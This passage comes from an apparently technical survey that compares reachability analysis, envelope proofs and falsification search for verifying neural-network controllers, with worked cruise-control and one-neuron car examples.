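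Reachability analysis also takes manual work. For the power grid, CORA used a decomposition based on knowledge of the application. For the oscillators, its team split the initial set into 13 parts and inserted two artificial boundaries by hand to stop the enclosure from growing too fast. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the most precise reachability methods scale poorly, so someone often has to find a compromise between precision and scalability. Still, adjusting a step size takes less specialised skill than inventing an invariant, and a bad choice usually means only running the analysis again.

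Mitsch's main objection is that over-approximation limits guarantees in practice to a horizon of seconds, which covers little of a flight of several hours. This objection is decisive for a controller that runs continuously, but not for a 10-second manoeuvre with a verified end state.

For many projects, the choice between an envelope proof and a reachability tool may depend on whether the network or the plant changes more often. If engineers retrain the network every week and the plant stays the same, they can use one envelope proof for every version. If they keep changing the plant, they may need a new envelope each time, whereas a reachability tool needs only the new equations and perhaps new settings.

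### Using one method's output in another

An inconclusive reachability result can narrow a falsification tool's search. Suppose an engineer cuts the one-neuron car's initial set [1, 3.05] into 41 pieces, each 0.05 wide, and uses linear bounds to enclose the next position from each piece. Only the enclosures for the top two pieces, from 2.95 to 3.05, touch the unsafe set. Half of the starting positions in those pieces lead to a crash, compared with one in 41 over the whole interval. *RampoNN* (2025) uses reachability-guided falsification to search for vulnerabilities in computer-controlled physical systems.

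A network verifier can guide a search in the same way, as in the highway study. Teuber and colleagues also found a concrete cruise-control crash by sampling starting states from NCubeV's counterexample regions.

The safety margin from an envelope could also replace the usual robustness value as the quantity that a search minimises. In the coasting example, the gap is 6 but the margin is −2, meaning the car can no longer stay safe. In other states, a negative margin may be a false alarm if the envelope assumes a worse environment than the simulator produces, so the search still has to run the trajectory to the end.

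Teuber and colleagues suggest, as future work, using Mosaic to check neural barrier certificates, whose conditions also combine a network with nonlinear arithmetic. If this works, projects without a known envelope could use the same verifier as projects with one.

Once a property is proved, a search is most useful for testing the proof's assumptions. The cruise-control guarantee, for example, covers only gaps up to 100, but a real car can fall further behind and then catch up. If it returns to a gap of 100 with a closing speed above about 141, even full braking can't prevent a crash. A falsification tool can look for such a trajectory by treating any departure from the proved range as a violation.
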